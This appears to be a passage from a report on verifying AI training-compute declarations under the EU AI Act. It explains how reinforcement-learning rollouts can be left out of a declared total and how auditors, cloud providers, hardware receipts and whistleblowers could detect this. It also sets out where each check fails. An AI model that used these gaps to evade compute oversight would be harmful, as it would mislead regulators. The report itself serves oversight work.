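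Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it. Over the next six months, it uses 0.4 × 10^24 FLOP on rollouts for simulated programming tasks and 0.6 × 10^24 in the trainer, then releases an improved version. The new version's cumulative total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer adds the trainer's compute but records the rollouts as inference, it reports 9.8 × 10^24. If it doesn't update the total at all, it reports 9.2 × 10^24.

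As with user traffic, recital 111's reference to activities before deployment is a weak reason to stop counting at the first release, because the new version's training still happens before that version is deployed. A dated list of saved weights showing which version each came from would reveal the later training. When the rollouts are answers to paying users, as at Cursor, they belong in cost of revenue but may also count as training compute, so the accounting label doesn't determine whether to count them.

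### Definitions that count only weight updates

A developer can also leave out rollouts while labelling every job correctly. If it defines training compute as the work that updates weights, it will count the trainer's passes and exclude the generator's. The Commission uses similar words for its narrower measure. A company that used that measure to find out whether it had a general-purpose model might later use the same number to check for systemic risk, where the cumulative measure applies.

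Labels by cluster, team or invoice exclude only the rollouts that weren't labelled as training, whereas a narrow definition of training excludes all rollouts, along with the graders. This last omission is the easiest to correct if the developer states its definition, because a reader can see that generation is missing and ask for the number of generated tokens. The trainer's input records would show that the answers came from the model and not from an existing data set.

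### Deliberate relabelling

No developer is known to have deliberately relabelled rollouts as inference to lower its declared compute. This is weak reassurance, because companies report compute in categories too broad to reveal this kind of relabelling. Anthropic's accounts, for instance, would look the same whatever it had told a regulator about its rollouts.

Ordinary bookkeeping could produce every omission described above, so a low figure alone is weak evidence of intent to underreport. Relabeling work would be more suspicious if it happened just as a model approached a threshold and the work stayed the same. It would also be more suspicious if a developer called the same jobs research in its accounts and customer service in its declaration. Even then, two departments might have used different definitions without consulting each other. The dates on their written policies would help show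 which explanation was right.

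## How to check whether a declared figure includes rollouts

Regulators in the EU, the US and the UK rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in all three and found no independent technical mechanism for verifying those figures. Anyone checking whether a declared total includes rollouts therefore has to start by asking the developer. This takes almost no effort, and it will often answer the question, because an ordinary bookkeeping error can leave rollouts out.

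### Ask for the definition and three numbers

A short letter to the developer should ask:

- which definition of training compute the figure uses, and whether it includes generation
- how many rollout tokens the generators produced, including those later discarded
- how many rollout tokens the trainer processed, counting repeats
- how many chips generated rollouts, for how long and in which clusters

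The last question should explicitly mention serving clusters. Gao and colleagues describe companies with one cluster for training, one for rollouts and one for serving, and a developer might otherwise list only the cluster it built for rollouts.

An auditor can test the answers with one division:

ratio = reinforcement learning FLOP ÷ (active weights × tokens the trainer processed)

A ratio of 6 means that the developer counted only the trainer's compute. Including generation raises the ratio to 8 if the trainer used every generated token once, and should raise it to 26 if the trainer used only one in ten. The 50-billion-weight model in the example trained on 12 trillion rollout tokens. Its ratio is 6 using the trainer's 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP and 8 using the full 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

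A result of 6 is a clear sign that rollouts were left out, but a result of 8 doesn't prove that they were counted. For rollouts of 32,768 tokens, comparing each token with earlier ones adds about a third to that model's compute, so a developer that included this work but counted only the trainer would also get 8. Adding one pass by a reference model of the same size would also raise the result from 6 to 8. The auditor therefore has to ask for the formula as well as the result.

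The questions fail if the developer lies or the person answering doesn't know about generators that another team runs. A blank answer is still informative, because a developer that can't say how many tokens it generated can't have used a token count to calculate the FLOP used to generate them.

### Recalculate the total in two ways

With these numbers, the auditor can estimate the total from tokens and again from chip time, then compare the two. Erben and colleagues recommend this comparison to regulators and would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They note that two estimates made in good faith can differ by up to a factor of two, so a small gap is weak evidence of misreporting.

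Leaving out rollouts almost never causes a tenfold gap. In the example, omitting generation lowers the total by 11%, from 1.08 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The total would be ten times too small only if generation made up 90% of all training compute. To reach that share, even a developer that did nothing but reinforcement learning would have to train on only about one in 27 of the tokens it generated.

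Agreement between the two estimates can mislead too. If the developer in the example leaves the generators out of both, each estimate gives 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning and omits a quarter of the compute.

The auditor can learn more by checking whether the reported chips could have done the reported work. Generating 12 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At full speed, the 6,000 generator chips could have performed 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the time they ran, so they needed 5% utilisation, which is plausible. If the developer had listed only the trainer's 3,000 chips, those chips would have needed 40% utilisation to generate the rollouts and train on them. That is twice the highest rate Denain and Wu assume for reinforcement learning, so the auditor should ask whether other chips were used.

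Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating chip-hours from the energy used in training. If each chip in the example draws 0.7 kilowatts, all 9,000 chips would use about 7 gigawatt-hours during the 46 days of reinforcement learning, of which the trainer's chips would use 2.3 gigawatt-hours. If the developer reported a figure near 2.3, it probably measured only the trainer. Generators may draw less power than trainers, so a figure somewhat below 7 could still include the rollouts.

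They also suggest estimating a model's pre-training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a poor test for rollouts, because a model that scores much higher than its declared compute predicts may have had a lot of reinforcement learning, but it may also have had better data.

All these calculations use the developer's own numbers, apart from the benchmark scores. As Erben and colleagues acknowledge, comparing them can't detect fraudulent reporting.

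### Reconcile the tokens

Token reconciliation compares the number of tokens a serving fleet generated with the number its operator can explain. It requires the inference engines' count of all tokens they generated, and separate logs of use by paying customers, free users and staff.

Take a hypothetical fleet that generates 9.0 × 10^14 tokens in a quarter. Billing, free-use and staff logs explain 8.8 × 10^14 of them, which leaves 2 × 10^13, or 2.2%. If a model with 50 billion active weights wrote the missing tokens, generating them took:

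2 × (5 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13) = 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fifth of the EU's threshold, so a gap that would seem negligible to the finance department can determine a model's legal status.

The 2.2% gap may be an error. If the engine count and the usage logs were each wrong by 1%, the difference between them could be off by almost 1.8 × 10^13 tokens, nearly the whole gap. Load tests, repeated requests after a failure, and evaluations also produce tokens that nobody pays for. Hidden reasoning can cause a much larger false gap if the usage logs count only the text that users see.

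The auditor can reduce the problem by reconciling only some of the fleet's tokens, such as those generated by weights the company had not released. Customers can't have requested those unless they were testing a new version. Suppose unreleased weights produced 3 × 10^13 tokens, and evaluation logs explain 1 × 10^13. The gap is still 2 × 10^13 tokens, but it is now two thirds of the total, which is too large for a 1% error to explain.

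Reconciliation can also account for every token when rollouts are present. Researchers' rollouts may appear in the staff log, so the auditor should ask for staff use by purpose. Answers to customers that later become training data, as at Cursor, appear in the usage logs, so the auditor also needs to know which data the training program read.

There appears to be no published test of this method for finding rollouts. The closest support comes from *Beyond Training* (2026), which assesses 20 ways to oversee models in use. It rates accounting for reasoning and cached tokens as deployable, but for measuring inference compute, not for finding rollouts. A developer would still have to keep separate token counts for each model, because the same number of tokens takes only a tenth as much FLOP on a model with 5 billion active weights as on one with 50 billion.

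An auditor who doubts the serving logs could recompute some of the answers in them. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common inference engines can give results that are repeatable down to the last bit if the auditor has the right information about how they ran. Rounding errors in the results depend on the software and hardware, and Cankaya proposes using them as a signature, partly to detect unreported work in the same batch as a declared request. The method would not detect rollouts that ran separately, such as at night when no customers were using the chips.

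### Look for traces that serving doesn't leave

An auditor with access to job settings, network records and storage can look for the features that distinguish rollouts from customer traffic. This is harder than comparing totals, because someone has to know the developer's systems well enough to interpret the records.

Frequent weight deliveries are probably the easiest trace of rollouts to find. A 50-billion-weight model takes up about 100 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. If each generator received a full copy every 12 minutes, as often as Apple's did, it would receive 120 copies, or 12 terabytes, a day. Sending only the changed weights might reduce that to 2%, or 240 gigabytes. The smaller volume would be easier to overlook, but the deliveries would still arrive at regular intervals.

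*Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that leaves several other traces. Finished rollouts go into a shared buffer, from which the trainer takes its batches. The generators recompute their key-value caches each time they receive new weights. A separate cluster can score the answers, and the training system reaches it through ordinary web requests. A rollout can therefore leave records on the generator, in the buffer and at the scoring service, even if the scheduler tagged the original job as inference.

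An auditor who sees only request logs may mistake rollouts for customer traffic. In the system behind *Avalon-M1* (2026), rollouts go through an OpenAI-compatible interface, which many ordinary applications use to call a model. But the server also records the exact tokens, their log-probabilities and which parts of the model processed them, a combination customers rarely need.

At eight bytes for each token's identity and probability, the example's 12 trillion rollout tokens would take up 96 terabytes of saved data. The timing of requests is another clue, because a trainer typically launches a whole batch of tasks at once, as Gholipour and colleagues point out.

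Each of these traces can have another cause, such as an evaluation or an engineer investigating a fault. Several together are stronger evidence, but the best evidence is a record of the answers reaching a trainer.

It therefore makes sense to trace answers back from the trainer. For a sample of the batches the trainer read, the auditor identifies which machines generated the answers, then checks how the developer classified those machines' hours. This works wherever the answers were generated, and it also reveals any bought from another company. The tracing should include rejected answers, which never reached the trainer but still count under the European Commission's rules.

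The main weakness of this check is that the developer may have deleted the records. Token probabilities have little use after an update, so a developer has an ordinary reason to delete them and free up 96 terabytes of storage. A regulator that wants to check a run this way should ask the developer, before the run begins, to keep a summary of each batch with its token count, weight version and generator.

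### Classify what the chips are doing

Workload classification uses signals such as power and memory use to infer what a chip is doing, without access to the model or its data. A classifier can take few resources to run, but building and testing one requires many labelled examples, and the readings have to be trustworthy.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings from Nvidia's standard monitoring software once a second on nine GPU models. The readings included power, temperature, memory use and clock speeds. Their data covered 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours. The workloads included 93 kinds of machine learning training, 40 of inference and 19 of other computing, although a table in the paper gives 16 for the last group.

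They calculated 166 features from these readings, such as how much power use varied and whether it rose and fell in a regular cycle. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then classified each 30-second stretch and was right 98.2% of the time about whether the chip was training a model. The researchers tested it on runs it had not learned from, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising a particular run.

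The tests also included training runs disguised to look like other work, which made up 59 of the 93 training workloads. The classifier caught most disguises it had not seen before, but only 43% to 87% of runs in the hardest group. It also mistook other work for training about 3% of the time. At that rate, a fleet of 25,000 serving chips would produce about 765 false alarms at any moment, so an inspector would need to look for patterns that persisted or covered many chips.

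Rahman and Tajdari compare their results with those of WAVE, another system, which they report is 87% to 93% accurate. WAVE's figure measures how well it distinguishes families of inference from one another, while theirs measures how well their classifier distinguishes training from everything else. They also report that WAVE's detailed measurements increase running time by 1,200% to 5,300%, which would make continuous monitoring impractical.

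Neither result shows that a classifier can recognise rollouts. Rahman and Tajdari list image classification, language model inference, speech recognition and image generation among their inference workloads, but not reinforcement learning rollouts. Their description of WAVE doesn't mention rollouts either.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor clamped around a GPU's power cable. A detector built only from recordings of idling and declared inference flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The test used one chip and a very small model, with 168 million weights, and Kimpson found that incomplete or corrupt recordings of the declared work can undermine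 the method.

Kimpson counts a window as training only if it contains a complete optimiser step, which changes the weights. A generator that runs separately from the trainer never performs one. The declared inference included generating tokens, so rollouts would probably pass as permitted work.

A classifier that labels a generator "inference" is correct, but whether the generator's FLOP belong in training compute depends on how its answers are used, which can't be determined from a chip's power use. With a perfect classifier, an auditor of the example run would find 3,000 chips training and 6,000 doing inference, and adding up only the training chips would produce the same undercount as before.

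Classification can still help an auditor find an undeclared trainer. If the signals show weight updates in a cluster that supposedly only serves customers, the auditor can ask where the trainer gets its answers. A future classifier might also recognise rollouts by their timing, since the answers in a batch start together, the batch shrinks as they finish, and generation then pauses for new weights. It would need testing against large overnight customer jobs, which could look similar.

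### Hardware that signs its own records

In the most ambitious check, the chips would keep a record of their work that the owner can't alter. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read all the data going in and out. The second processor would sign receipts showing how much computation went into each result.

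For rollouts, this could work as follows:

1. A generator writes an answer, and its second processor signs a receipt for the FLOP used.
2. The receipt goes to the trainer with the answer.
3. The trainer's second processor adds those FLOP to the ones used for the update.
4. The finished weights carry a total that includes both.

The scheme would let a regulator confirm that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the model's design. It would count rollouts regardless of what the developer called the cluster that generated them.

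The total will be too low if any receipts are missing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a developer could hide the results of earlier computation in "external data", which would leave the FLOP that produced them out of the total. Rollouts sent from another cluster as an ordinary data file would be an example. The paper proposes logging the amount of data from each outside source, along with a hash, a short code that identifies the data's exact contents. A log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes. The regulator could use it to spot data of unknown origin, but the developer would still have to explain how much compute went into that data.

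Discarded rollouts create a similar gap. The Commission counts rejected answers as well as those used in training, but a system that traces receipts back from the final weights may find only the ones the trainer used. The program that selects answers would have to forward the receipts for rejected answers too for the total to be right.

Petrie and colleagues also describe compute accounting, in which a developer adds up the signed records of everything its data centres did and shows that the total matches their capacity. A fleet of 25,000 serving chips has 18 million chip-hours available over 30 days. If records of customer service and idle time covered only 12 million, the developer would have to account for the other 6 million, which is how much the overnight rollouts used in the earlier example.

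Matching hours is easier than matching FLOP, because a chip that generates tokens runs at only a small fraction of its peak speed. Even if a developer records all its work, the recorded FLOP could fall far below the fleet's theoretical capacity, and a gap that large could also hide unrecorded work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best utilisation a given workload can achieve among the problems that researchers still need to solve.

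None of this is ready to use. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip compute metering as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that no working prototypes existed. Ansari also cited an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to deploy them widely enough. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track FLOP, but the company designed them for debugging, and they offer weak protection against an owner who wants to falsify their readings. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that designers still have to work out how to resist physical tampering and protect trade secrets.

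Baker and colleagues also consider devices outside the chip, such as taps on the network between chips. Some versions could work with existing hardware. A tap would be especially useful for rollouts because the weights and answers have to travel between the generator and the trainer. However, suitable taps and the software to interpret their data still need to be developed.

### Who can demand each check

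The EU's AI Office is in the best position to ask for the definition, the token counts and the chip numbers. According to Erben and colleagues, Article 91(1) of the AI Act lets it request documentation and information from developers, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Article 53 also requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use, even if they declare a total below 10^25 FLOP. Developers below that threshold are the most important to check, because they may be below it only because they left out rollouts.

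The AI Office could reasonably use the same power to ask for token reconciliations and summaries of the trainer's batches, but it would still depend on what the developer supplied. Erben and colleagues note that direct verification would require the authority, or a third party it trusts, to have access to the hardware.

Cloud providers have their own records of the chips a developer rents from them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could use the billing and technical data they already collect to estimate how much compute a customer used and what kind of work it did. For rollouts, providers could most usefully confirm the number of chip-hours in each cluster. They couldn't normally tell what the developer did with the model's answers, because that would require access to the developer's code and data.

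A provider's usual test for training could also miss the rollout generators. Erben and colleagues suggest identifying large trainers by looking for customers with tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, but generators can run in smaller groups on slower links. The provider's record of all the chips a customer rented gives only an upper limit on the compute used for training on those chips, and it leaves out data centres that the developer owns.

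These records may also be hard to get, because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud providers for data to support their declarations. A developer whose declaration is accurate could easily provide the generators' chip-hours this way.

An outside auditor's access depends on what the developer agrees to or the law requires. A contract to check for rollouts should cover the serving clusters and the trainer's input records, because an auditor who can examine only the systems labelled "training" might confirm every number in the declaration without seeing the hardware that generated the rollouts.

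Whistleblowers can reveal what records mean, even though they have no power to demand them. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of it. An engineer may know that the jobs on a serving cluster were rollouts, or that a manager relabelled them as the total approached the threshold. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to implement, though the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the organisation. A large rollout run usually involves people from research, infrastructure and serving, so it would be hard to keep deliberate relabelling within a small group.
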